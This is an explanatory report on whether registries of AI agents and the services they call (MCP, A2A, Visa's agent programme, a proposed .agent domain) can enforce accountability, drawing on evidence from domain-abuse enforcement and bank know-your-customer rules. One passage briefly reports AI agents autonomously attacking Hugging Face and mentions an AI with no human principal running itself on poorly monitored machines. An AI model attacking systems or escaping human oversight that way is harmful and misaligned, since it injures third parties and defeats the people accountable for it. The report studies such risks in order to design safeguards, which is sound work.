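# Registries of AI agents and the services they use as a chokepoint for AI accountability

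## What is a registry of agent-reachable services?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or organization, such as calling software, buying goods or sending messages. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent uses a large language model to plan, uses an outside tool, observes the result, and repeats. During this loop, the agent can also look for a new tool.

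An agent-reachable service is anything an agent can find and call programmatically, such as a payment interface, a database or another agent. A registry is a record of agents or of these services, run by a body called the registry operator, with rules on who may be listed, what the operator checks and who can be removed. Relying parties, such as shopping platforms, browsers and other agents, consult the registry before dealing with an agent or service.

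People who work on AI accountability have become interested in registries because agents now generate a lot of traffic and often nobody can tell whose they are. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, which put non-human traffic at more than 50% of internet traffic and growth in requests from AI agents at more than 1,700%. If agents and services find each other through a few registries, the operators of those registries might be able to impose requirements on them.

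### Paying an invoice

In October 2026 the payment firms BILL, Billtrust and Visa launched a live pilot in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' online portals, according to Bramwell's *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026). The agents pay with tokenised credentials, which stand in for the real account details, and no human authenticates the payment, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026).

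Suppose a bakery owes its flour mill $4,000. The owner approves the invoice and tells an agent to pay it. The bakery is the agent's principal, the person or organization that the agent acts for and that can answer for it. The steps below combine open protocols into one possible route from request to payment. Commercial products skip some of these steps and merge others.

The agent needs to know that a payment service exists, and usually someone has set this up in advance. Much agent software reaches outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that contains the agent the host. The host opens a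 separate client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools such as "pay invoice" or "check balance". The host controls which connections to allow and handles the user's consent. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to see the whole conversation or the other servers.

The base protocol has no way for a host to find out which servers exist. Jimenez and colleagues point out that clients start with server addresses or launch commands in their settings. If the bakery's accounting package came with a payment server built in, no registry is involved at this step, though a developer may have picked that server from one months earlier. If the package lacks a payment server, the agent or its developer can search a registry for one. MCP has an official registry, and companies also run their own. For example, Google Cloud's *Call an agent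 using its registry A2A endpoint* explains how to look up an agent's address in Google's registry, which requires a viewing permission.

The agent next needs the mill's network address. The invoice probably carries the mill's web domain, say mill.example. The agent's software looks up that domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The lookup depends on a registry that nobody built with agents in mind, because the mill's domain works only as long as a domain registry lists it.

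If the mill has its own agent, the bakery's agent then fetches that agent's Agent Card. It does this through the other protocol that recurs in this field, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. An Agent Card is a file at a fixed location on the mill's domain that lists the agent's name, skills, addresses and authentication methods (Ghumare 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The mill writes the card itself, so the listed skills are the mill's own description of what its agent can do.

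An agent uses MCP to call a tool and A2A to hand work to another agent whose tools, memory and model it cannot see. One program often uses both. The mill's agent, for example, accepts the payment message over A2A and then calls the mill's bookkeeping software over MCP, and the bakery cannot see that second call. A2A does not require a registry. According to a 2025 version of the A2A project's discovery page, developers can put a card, or its address, straight into the calling program, and the protocol defines no standard interface for registries.

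Both sides then have reason to check each other's identity. The bakery's agent checks the mill's digital certificate, a signed statement from an organization called a certificate authority that a given key belongs to a given domain name. The certificate shows that the agent has reached mill.example, but not that mill.example belongs to the people who delivered the flour or that the program answering there is honest. Jimenez and colleagues list this among the open problems, because a domain certificate alone does not establish trust in the agent behind it, and no standard connects the identity that a DNS lookup returns to the trust that a transaction needs.

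The mill also wants to know who is calling. Usually, the agent presents a login token for a customer account. Visa offers another method, the Trusted Agent Protocol. As VentureBeat describes it, Visa vets agents and gives each one it approves its own signing key, which the agent uses to sign its visits to merchants' sites. Visa presents the signature as a way for merchants to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. The registry at this step is Visa's set of approved agents.

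The last step is the call itself. In MCP, this is a short message containing the name of the tool, the details of the payment, and the name and version of the calling software. The software's name and version identify the program but not the bakery, so any link to the bakery comes from the login. In A2A, the agent sends a message and usually gets back a task with an identifier and a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected.

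A signed record can also show an agent's authority to spend. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, describes two such records in the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google contributed to the alliance. A Checkout Mandate lists what the user wants to buy, and a Payment Mandate specifies the amount, the means of payment and the timing. Both start "open", containing only limits, and become "closed" with one specific amount when the purchase is final. The mill, or a bank in a later dispute, can then check who allowed the agent to do what.

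This call does not pass through a registry. A registry is involved only if the mill, the card network or some gateway in between looks up the agent before letting the message through. The newest version of MCP makes that lookup easier to build, since each request now stands alone and carries the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read. But relying parties still decide whether to do it.

### The caller and the party called

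The bakery's agent calls the mill's payment service. A registry can record either the agent or the service, and that choice determines whether the bakery or the mill comes under pressure to be accountable.

If the operator registers services, the mill must prove its identity and perhaps meet a security standard, and it could lose customers if it drops off the list. That would help against a fraudster who sets up a fake mill portal, but not against a buyer's agent that floods honest portals with bogus payments. If the operator registers agents, the rules apply to the bakery or, more likely, to the provider that built and runs the agent, and the penalty is losing access. Registering agents does nothing about the fake portal.

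The official MCP Registry lists the services being called, while Visa's programme lists the callers. Callers otherwise get little coverage in registries. MCP used to rely on a scheme in which client programs registered automatically with each service's login system. The July 2026 version deprecates that scheme in favour of metadata documents in which clients describe themselves, so a service can learn what program is calling without a central list of callers.

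This division is less clear when agents use other agents as services. The mill's agent receives a call when the bakery pays, then makes one a second later when it asks a bank to confirm that the money has arrived. A registry entry that covers the agent in one role may contain no information about the other.

### Four things that go by the name of registry

People use the word "registry" loosely. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs that have little in common. The MCP Registry is one central list. An A2A Agent Card is a file that each host publishes, and there is no list of these files. The AGNTCY directory spreads its entries over many servers, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory for use inside companies. NANDA is a format for cryptographically verifiable facts about an agent. For accountability,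 it is more useful to sort registries by what a relying party gets from them.

The official MCP Registry is a catalogue that helps callers find servers. It lists descriptions of servers, including where to get or reach them, but holds no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of the web domain, or the account on the code-sharing site GitHub, that appears in the entry's name. The registry leaves scanning for security flaws to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the entries.

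A naming system turns a stable name into a location. DNS is the standard one on the internet, and several proposals would add records for agents to it. By October 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had approved a charter for a working group on the subject. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) commits the group to a mechanism that builds on existing protocols, with DNS as a candidate. For now, the group's scope excludes searching the wider internet for agents, managing their identities, and evaluating whether to trust them, among other things.

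A credential issuer vouches for something about the holder. Certificate authorities do this for domain names and Visa does it for shopping agents.

A legal register is a record that a state keeps or requires someone else to keep. The law requires an entry in it before a certain activity is allowed, as with vehicle registration. Some lawmakers want AI agents or their providers to be listed in a legal register.

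Removal, meaning any act that ends an entry's effect, differs a good deal among them.

| Kind of registry | What the operator does | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Delists the entry | New callers no longer find the service by searching | Calls from anyone who already has the address |
| Naming system | Suspends the name | Calls that use the name, once stored copies of the address expire | Calls to a new name or to the bare numerical address |
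| Credential issuer | Revokes the credential | Dealings with relying parties that check for it | Dealings with everyone who does not check |
| Legal register | Strikes the entry off | The right to operate | The software, until an authority acts against whoever runs it |

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry can manually take down spam or malicious servers, but publishers currently cannot delete their own entries, according to the Model Context Protocol project's FAQ. Agent applications are supposed to read marketplaces that copy the registry, perhaps once an hour, rather than the registry itself. Marketplaces are free to keep their own lists, so a takedown from the registry reaches users only if the marketplaces they use also apply it.

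### Who answers for an agent

A person harmed by an AI agent cannot sue it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that agents are not legal entities, so courts and regulators can act on an agent's conduct only if they can connect it to a human or a company. This is easy for the bakery's agent, which logged in under the bakery's account. It is harder when the mill receives a hundred false orders from agents it has never dealt with, running on rented servers under throwaway accounts. Many online services know their users only by pseudonym, and the paper notes that dealings between agents have no login system comparable to the one for human users.

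The problem arose in 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the breach to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues think other cases will be harder, such as when an attacker deploys agents and hides the trail, or when an AI without any human principal runs itself on poorly monitored machines. Agents also lack the continuity that makes identity papers work for people. Someone can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, and it may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

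The usual proposal is what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, in which someone authenticates a legal identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which the public can see but only certain people can trace to an owner. Binding does not necessarily settle who is to blame, because the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them might each be partly responsible.

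Hadfield and colleagues turn this into a design built around a registry. An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to a principal and issues an identifier that reveals nothing by itself. A counterparty can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for more information, such as what the principal has authorized the agent to do. If the agent causes harm, the sensitive records can be opened through due process of law. The design is easy to adopt because it needs no new legislation and checking is optional, but a counterparty that doesn't check gets no protection from it.

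Knowing whom to sue is of limited use if the harm is large and the principal is poor or abroad, so there is interest in using registries to prevent harm as well as to trace it.

### What would make a registry a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an intermediary that others cannot easily do without, so rules placed on it reach everyone who depends on it. Chan and colleagues argue that because an agent does harm through its interactions, restricting those interactions restricts the harm. They imagine a certification system that would warn others away from agents without certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites that lack an encrypted connection.

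Whether a particular registry can play that part depends on five conditions. Failing one is probably enough to undo the others.

1. The registry is hard to avoid. An agent that can pay invoices just as well without an entry loses nothing when the operator strikes it off.
2. The operator knows who is responsible. Otherwise the same people can come back the next morning under a new name.
3. The operator learns of violations. A registry holds entries and the harm happens in calls, which the operator normally does not see, so word has to come from somewhere else.
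4. The operator can impose a removal that hurts. Losing a place in a search list may cost a service with steady customers very little, while losing its name can cost it all of them at once.
5. The operator has a reason to act. Checks cost money and each refusal turns a customer away, so an operator that faces no legal duty, liability or loss of reputation will tend to let things pass.

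## Has domain registration worked as a point of enforcement?

When the bakery's agent looks up mill.example, it relies on companies that could disable that name. These companies can therefore already cut agents off from a service, and researchers have measured how well that power works. Domain companies act on many of the cases that reach them, but criminals still buy millions of domain names.

### From ICANN to the mill

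The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, coordinates the system. It decides which generic top-level domains exist (endings such as .com, .org or .shop) and contracts with one operator, called a registry, to run each. Verisign, for example, is the registry for .com. A registry keeps the master list of names under its ending and sets the terms of registration. It usually leaves the selling to registrars, companies such as GoDaddy or Namecheap that ICANN accredits after checking their finances and technical competence. The buyer, here the mill, is called the registrant. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 1,591 top-level domains of all kinds in July 2024.

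ICANN signs one standard contract with registries, the Registry Agreement, and another with registrars, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement. The registrar has its own terms with the registrant. Since ICANN has no contract with the registrant, it can only press the registrar or the registry to act, and its heaviest sanction is to end that company's contract.

This arrangement mostly doesn't cover country-code endings such as .de and .cn. ICANN has no agreement with their operators on how to handle abuse, so the response depends on local law and each operator's policies. The arrangement does cover generic endings, which account for 63% of all domains and about 82% of those on security blocklists, according to Interisle (2026), a consultancy that studies cybercrime.

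### Switching off a fake mill

Suppose a fraudster buys mill-invoices.example, copies the mill's payment portal and waits for bakeries to log in. One bakery's owner spots the trick and reports it to the registrar. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a registrar's guide for its customers, says a useful report must do more than call the site suspicious. It should include the exact address, the type of abuse, screenshots, times, and an explanation of how the domain is involved.

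If the evidence holds up, the registrar or the registry can delete the domain name. More often they suspend it, which removes it from the zone file (the published list that lookups depend on) but leaves it registered. A registry can also keep the name active and point it at a server the registry controls, so that victims no longer reach the fraudster.

All three methods affect the whole domain name. If criminals had instead broken into the real mill's website and hidden a fake login page there, suspending the name would also have cut off the mill's customers. In such cases, the hosting company or the site's owner has to remove the page. The same problem would arise with agents. A company that offers ten tools under one domain would lose all ten if the registrar suspended the name because of one.

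If the registrar ignores the report, the bakery can complain to ICANN. ICANN's compliance staff check that the bakery went to the registrar first, then send the registrar a notice. ICANN can follow up with further notices, then a formal notice of breach, and can then suspend or terminate the registrar's accreditation.

### Which harms count

ICANN's contracts cover five harms under the name "DNS abuse":

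- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money
- malware, or harmful software
- botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely
- pharming, which redirects people to a fake site even when they have the right address
- spam, but only when it delivers one of the other four

Trademark disputes, copyright complaints and disputes with shops go elsewhere, and ICANN rejects complaints about website content as outside its scope. An AI agent that overspends its principal's budget or leaks a customer's records would not fit any of the five categories either, unless it also did something like phishing.

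Legislators can add grounds for domain takedowns without ICANN's involvement. According to CircleID's *Looking Ahead*, every EU financial policy since December 2024 has included the takedown or deletion of domains as an enforcement measure.

Before 2024, registrars had to deal with abuse complaints, but their contracts did not clearly define what they had to do or how fast. The amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 require registrars and registries to act to stop or disrupt the five harms when they have good evidence. In CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023), the chair of the registrars' group at ICANN described the goal as a baseline duty to take "reasonable and appropriate" measures.

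Those words leave much to the registrar's judgment. The amendments also don't require registrars to vet buyers before a sale. An older clause requires accurate contact details, but ICANN gives registrars 15 days after registration to verify them, and a phishing campaign can succeed within hours.

### Two years of enforcement

ICANN (2024) credited its enforcement work in the first two months with the suspension of 2,528 domain names and the disabling of 328 phishing websites. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, according to ICANN figures reported by NiceNIC. About 66% led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8% led to steps that disrupted it, often where criminals had compromised somebody else's domain. The investigations contributed directly to action against more than 25,000 domains, or close to 50 per investigation, so one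 case often covers many domains.

ICANN (2026) counted about 11,500 complaints against registrars over phishing between June 2025 and May 2026. Over the same period, it sent registrars 203 first notices about phishing, 40 second notices, 18 escalated notices and one notice of breach. It did not suspend or terminate any registrar's accreditation over any of the five harms.

Much of the drop from 11,500 to 203 comes from complaints that ICANN had good reason to set aside. In an average month, it set aside about 370 phishing complaints because the domain was already suspended, and about 340 because nothing showed that the complainant had first contacted the registrar or registry. The lack of severe penalties is harder to interpret. Registrars may comply early, since a suspended domain was the most common outcome of the phishing cases ICANN closed, or the worst registrars may have little to fear.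 Interisle found that blocklists had flagged 88% of the new names one registrar sold in 2025, which suggests that the second explanation holds for at least a few companies.

ICANN has started to move away from waiting for complaints. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) would have staff rank companies by indicators of abuse, choose some for review and publish the results every quarter. One goal is to shorten the time reported domains stay online, though ICANN has not yet decided by how much.

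### How much abuse is left

Interisle counted about 85 million new generic domains in 2025. By 18 May 2026, security companies had put about 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists, which browsers, email providers and networks use to keep people away from dangerous addresses. Interisle judges that criminals registered about 98% of the blocklisted domains themselves and hijacked the rest.

Its higher figure of 20% also counts names that blocklists catch late or miss entirely. Some criminals wait months before using a new domain, because blocklist providers distrust young names. Based on what happened to the 2024 names, Interisle expects blocklists to catch another 2% of the 2025 names by the end of 2026, bringing the total to about 10.1 million. To estimate the names that blocklists miss, it uses a study by ICANN researchers of names that buyers had registered in batches. For every three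 blocklisted domains, the researchers found two more that had probably come from the same batches. Adding two-thirds to 10.1 million gives about 16.8 million, or 20% of the year's new names.

The 10% is a count, but the 20% is a projection that assumes the ratio from the batch study holds across all generic endings. The 20% might be too low, because the ICANN researchers left out batches of more than 1,000 names and Interisle found that criminals regularly buy far larger ones.

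The counts of 25,000 and 8.5 million domains measure different things, so they don't show that enforcement catches 0.3% of the problem. ICANN counts only domains that its own investigations helped to deal with, and registrars and registries suspend many others that ICANN never hears about. ICANN's count also covers two years of action on domains of any age, while Interisle counts domains by the year they were bought. Blocklists also include scam and fraud sites, which may fall outside the five harms.

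A fair measure would be the share of malicious domains that registrars and registries suspended for any reason. In Interisle's case studies of criminal groups, which come closest to this measure, only small percentages of the blocklisted domains had been suspended. This reflects worse on the registries than the 0.3% does, because it includes suspensions they made on their own initiative.

The abuse is also uneven. Five registrars sold half of all the blocklisted names. Blocklists had flagged about 1.9 million new .com names, but these were only 4.9% of new .com registrations, compared with 34.6% for .top and 72.9% for .locker. Some registries and registrars grew without attracting much abuse, so the differences are probably due in part to how each company runs its business.

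Interisle attributes this to registrars' financial incentives. Sales schemes that reward volume favour customers who repeatedly buy in bulk, and some of those customers are criminals. Even where they bring in little revenue, screening them costs the registrar money and may drive away better customers, while other people bear the losses from fraud.

### What puts phishers off

In a study funded by ICANN, Nosyk and colleagues looked for the features that draw phishers to one registrar rather than another. They collected 534,000 web addresses, on 108,000 domains, that three anti-phishing services had listed between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, they kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when a blocklist flagged them and were taken down at the domain level within a month. This left 28,000 malicious domains. They had registrar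 data for 14,474 of these, across 31 registrars and 165 domain endings.

They then described each registrar with 73 features in three groups. The first, registration attributes, included price, discounts, payment methods and free extras. The second, proactive checks, covered what a registrar checks before a sale. To test this, the researchers opened accounts with faulty details and tried to add names such as facebook-login-page to the shopping cart, stopping before payment. Only two registrars blocked the brand names. Twenty-six of the 31 sent an email to confirm the buyer's address, but only six checked that a phone number worked. The third group, reactive practices, covered how long malicious domains stayed up after a blocklist flagged them.

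The main analysis was a regression, which estimated how the number of phishing domains for each pair of registrar and domain ending, such as NameSilo and .top, changed with one feature while the others stayed fixed. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more phishing domains, and free services such as web hosting with 88% more. Strict registration restrictions, such as requiring proof of identity or a local presence, were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let programs open accounts or register names through an application programming interface (API) had 401% more, or about five times as many.

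The discount effect compounds because each dollar off multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by 1.49. A three-dollar discount multiplies it by 1.49 × 1.49 × 1.49, or about 3.3, so a seller that would attract 100 phishing domains at full price would attract about 330. The percentage probably does not stay constant for much larger discounts. At ten dollars off, which is within the range of discounts in the data, the formula gives a factor of 54.

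Low prices also attract legitimate buyers, so Nosyk and colleagues ran another model comparing individual malicious domains with 15,400 benign ones. Discounts attracted criminals more than legitimate buyers, and restrictions made a domain about 19% less likely to be malicious. The average phishing domain cost $4.71 and the average benign one $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

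The speed of takedown made little difference, probably because a few hours online can yield enough passwords to repay the price of the domain. This is the most important finding for agent registries, since most proposals for them rely on removal after the fact. However, the sample contains only domains taken down within a month, so it compares fast takedowns with slower ones. It cannot show what phishers would do if nobody took their domains down, or if every registrar acted within minutes.

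The model is also correlational, and ICANN warns that the 401% does not show that APIs cause abuse. A registrar with an API may also seek bulk buyers in ways the 73 features do not capture, and the data show which features a registrar offered but not whether the phisher used them. The figure also rests on few companies, since four of the 31 registrars allowed automated account creation and twelve allowed automated registration. One registrar, NameSilo, sold at least 30% of the domains in the sample, so its practices strongly influence the results. The study covers only phishing, and sellers of malware may buy domains differently.

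### Where the spammers went

The evidence from China's .cn domain is closer to an experiment. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, which found that the number of spam domains under .cn fell sharply after the registry began to demand more from registrants and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. The spammers moved to other top-level domains.

Price and paperwork changed together, so we cannot tell from this case which of them reduced abuse of .cn. But the case is evidence that a single registry can clean up its own domain ending without reducing spam overall, because spammers need only one lax seller. The improvement in .cn also did not last. ICANN notes that .cn is among the most abused endings although it still requires identity checks, while Denmark's .dk, which also checks identity, reports little abuse. ICANN attributes the difference to how well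 a registry carries out its checks and to the setting in which it works. Attackers can also get past a check with stolen identity documents.

### Scoring domain registration

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to avoid | Partly met | Anyone who wants strangers to find them needs a name, but a buyer refused by one registrar can go to another |
| Knows who is responsible | Mostly unmet | Most registrars confirm an email address and little else |
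| Learns of violations | Partly met | Blocklists and complaints supply evidence of phishing, but they miss many names |
| Removal that hurts | Met for businesses, unmet for criminals | A mill loses its website and email, a phisher loses a name that may have cost $2 |
| Reason to act | Weakly met | A contractual duty exists, but volume sales pay and ICANN rarely goes beyond notices |

Domain registration's poor record of identifying registrants does the most damage because it also makes removals less effective. In May 2025 the US government sanctioned FUNNULL, a criminal organization that bought domains in bulk, but Interisle found that it kept acquiring them. If a government cannot stop a known buyer from registering domains, a registrar that has only an unverified email address has little chance of recognizing a customer who returns under a new name.

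Removal works best against people who have something to lose. In Interisle's data, some domain endings popular with criminals had renewal rates as low as 0.5%, so most of their buyers would have abandoned the names anyway. Among the services agents use, a payment provider with steady customers resembles the mill, and a takedown would seriously threaten it. Someone who launches a thousand throwaway agents resembles the phisher. For that person, the checks have to come before registration, or registration has to cost enough that losing it matters.

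### A top-level domain for agents

In August 2026 the Agent Community, an association with nearly 30,000 members, applied to ICANN to create .agent, a domain ending with such checks built in. Nemethi (2026), in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, says that every name would have a known person or company answerable for whatever agents use it, and that anyone could check this from the name itself. The person's identity could stay private until there was a need to reveal it. An independent nonprofit, the Agent Community Foundation, would direct the policy.

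The applicants have proposed these rules as text for the registry's contract with ICANN, so that ICANN's compliance staff could enforce them. That would fill the largest gap in the table. As Nemethi summarizes them, though, the rules establish who is responsible for an agent but include little about how it must behave. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an adviser to the bid, goes further in *A critical and timely question*, proposing that anyone who registers an agent should carry liability insurance. She argues that an insurer with its own money at risk is a better judge than a marketing firm. Insurance would also make registration more expensive, and the phishing data suggest that higher prices are a good deterrent to abuse. Dyson expects strictness to come from the registry rather than from ICANN, which she calls "pretty laissez-faire," and ICANN's record with registrars gives some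 reason to agree.

Strict rules for .agent would have the same problem as those for .cn, since nothing would oblige an agent to use a .agent name. A fraudster's agent could operate from a .top domain or from no domain at all. The bid's supporters partly accept this. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* describes naming as a chokepoint, because whoever runs a namespace decides who gets a name, but it also proposes that holders of any domain could meet the same standard of verification. Under that plan, a .agent name would be a mark of trust, and it would be effective only if relying parties, such as the mill's payment portal, turned away agents that had neither the name nor an equivalent check.

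The community may not get to run .agent. ICANN published the applications on 7 October 2026, and CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* reported 13 applicants for the name, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company, Charleston Road Registry. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) called it the most contested name in the round, though some of the 13 may since have switched to fallback names, as the rules allowed. A community bid takes priority over the others if an independent panel awards it at least 12 of 16 points. Otherwise the contest can end in an ICANN auction, and Dyson says the foundation lacks the money to win one. The community's commitments would not bind a different winner.

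ICANN began evaluating the proposed names on 17 November 2026 and is taking formal objections until 16 March 2027. It has not set a date for settling contests. Nobody can register a .agent name yet. Nemethi expects the panel to reach the community's bid in 2027.

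## What do know-your-customer checks achieve?

Most domain registrars know little more about a buyer than a working email address. Banks must follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish a customer's identity before serving them and to watch for misuse afterwards. The rules are meant to combat money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money. Proposals for identity checks on agents often borrow from these rules, and researchers have had about 35 years to study how well they work.

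### An account for the fake mill

Suppose the fraudster behind mill-invoices.example applies for a bank account in the name of a new company, Mill Invoices Ltd, to collect the bakeries' money.

The bank starts by identifying the customer. It takes the company's registration details and the applicant's identity document and compares them with official records.

Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. If another company holds the shares, and a third company abroad owns that one, the bank should follow the chain until it reaches a person.

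Then the bank rates the customer's risk. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, wants banks to simplify their checks where the risk is low and tighten them where it is high, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). A mill with ten years of accounts would rate low, while a month-old company with a foreign owner would rate high and might have to prove where its money comes from.

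Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Say Mill Invoices told the bank to expect about twenty payments a month from local bakeries. If three hundred arrive and the whole balance is sent abroad the same evening, the bank's software should raise an alert for staff to examine.

If the staff cannot explain the pattern, the bank reports its suspicion to the authorities. It does not need the kind of evidence that a registrar wants before suspending a domain. US banks must also report cash transactions over $10,000, which gives criminals a reason to split large deposits into small ones.

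### Why banks comply

A bank needs a licence, and regulators can restrict how the bank uses it. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money. The Justice Department said the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years. The penalties came to more than $3 billion, and regulators capped the bank's assets, which limits its growth in the US. Regulators can also penalise businesses that fail to register. In 2023 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed a $3.4 billion penalty on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance for operating as an unregistered money business, according to the law firm Willkie.

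The fines may deter less than their size suggests. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank for money-laundering violations, and the fines raise share prices if they affect them at all. Some banks probably treat fines as a cost of doing business because launderers can be profitable customers. TD Bank's programme looked adequate on paper throughout.

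Pressure on US banks is also easing. *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026) reports that fines fell in 2025 amid deregulation and staff cuts at the regulators. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. Comments closed on 9 June, and the target for implementation is 12 months after a final rule (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). FinCEN presents the change as a shift from paperwork to results, but it would also make a bank with good paperwork harder to punish.

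### What the checks cost and how much crime they stop

The best-known estimate comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which compared the money authorities recover with the money criminals make and put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar intercepted.

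Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) reports other estimates, with authorities intercepting 0.1% to 1.1% of criminal money and direct costs of $200 billion to $400 billion a year. With $3 trillion in criminal money, these ranges imply spending of about $6 to $130 per dollar intercepted. Even $6 would be a bad bargain if interception were the only benefit.

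*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the money and payments blog *Moneyness*, argues that KYC checks make crime more expensive even when nobody seizes the proceeds. It draws on a study of six Dutch police investigations into brokers who smuggled drug money to Colombia. A typical shipment was €300,000. Changing it into €500 notes, paying couriers and covering the brokers' other costs and profit used up 10 to 15% of it, or €30,000 to €45,000. A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%, or €1,500.

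The argument is reasonable, but it rests on only six brokers, all of whom the police caught. A reader of the post pointed out that the underlying study describes its explanation for the smuggling as speculative. Many criminals may not pay the tax at all. In *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, Sharman (2025) recounts a debate on the subject and notes that drug dealers often take cash and spend it on more drugs and daily life without using a bank.

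Fracassi and colleagues tried to measure the effect on crime directly. Rich countries tend to have both stricter rules and less crime, so simply comparing countries would mislead. The researchers instead used the timing of FATF inspections. The FATF and its regional partners inspect each country about once a decade, in an order the FATF sets at the start of each round. Countries make over 85% of their improvements during the three years around an inspection. The timing therefore works somewhat like an experiment, with the countries not under inspection as the comparison group.

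Inspected countries detected 31% more money-laundering cases. The study found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the four years after inspection. The crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short to see an effect. Stricter rules might also deter some crimes while exposing others, and the two effects could cancel out in the statistics. The study measures the effect of tightening an existing system, so it cannot show what would happen if countries abolished that system.

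Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the wider literature and found no evidence that laundering has declined or become more difficult or expensive. But they found that the system helps police build cases against other crimes, because bank reports supply details and corroboration. Jeremy Weil, the FATF's vice-president, replied at the conference that the system is a work in progress and that future inspections will put more weight on results. Another objection raised at the conference was that nobody knows what the world would look like without the rules.

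The FATF's own assessments are only slightly more favorable. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But it rated 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed for effectiveness as low or moderate at preventing money laundering through private businesses. This gap between laws and results should worry anyone designing a registry of agents, because passing the rules was far easier than making them work.

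### Who gets past and who gets shut out

Companies with hidden owners are the largest gap. The FATF calls anonymous shell companies, which exist on paper and do little or no business, one of the most widely used methods of laundering money. About half of the assessed countries had adequate laws on finding the real, or beneficial, owner, but only 9% applied them with substantial success. The FATF's members have since agreed on tougher rules that require every country to have a register of beneficial owners or an equivalent.

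A fraudster can exploit the same weakness with a borrowed identity, by paying a student to open the account or appointing a nominee, who holds shares or a directorship for somebody else. The documents are genuine and the face matches the photograph, so the bank correctly identifies the customer. But the customer doesn't control the money, and only monitoring can reveal that.

Criminals can also go where the checks are weaker. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* describes research by Colella, Maskus and Peri on Caribbean financial centres that tightened their rules in 2009. US counties with more exposure to those centres lost offshore links and gained new businesses, especially ones that handle a lot of cash. Laundering appears to have moved to the US, much as spammers left .cn for other domain endings.

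The checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Regulators told banks to judge customers case by case, but threatened to fine banks for keeping customers who proved too risky. Sharman writes that banks responded by dropping whole classes of customers, such as the firms that migrants use to send money home. This made sense for the banks, since a remittance firm brings in modest fees and one bad client could lead to a very large fine. Some low-income countries have lost banking links altogether. A registry operator that faced heavy penalties for admitting bad agents and none for refusing good ones would have the same reason to turn away small or foreign developers.

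### Domain buyers and cloud customers

Legislators have extended parts of KYC to other businesses, including domain name companies. Article 28 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete data on who holds each domain name. They must also answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours, according to *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* (Moynihan, 2024).

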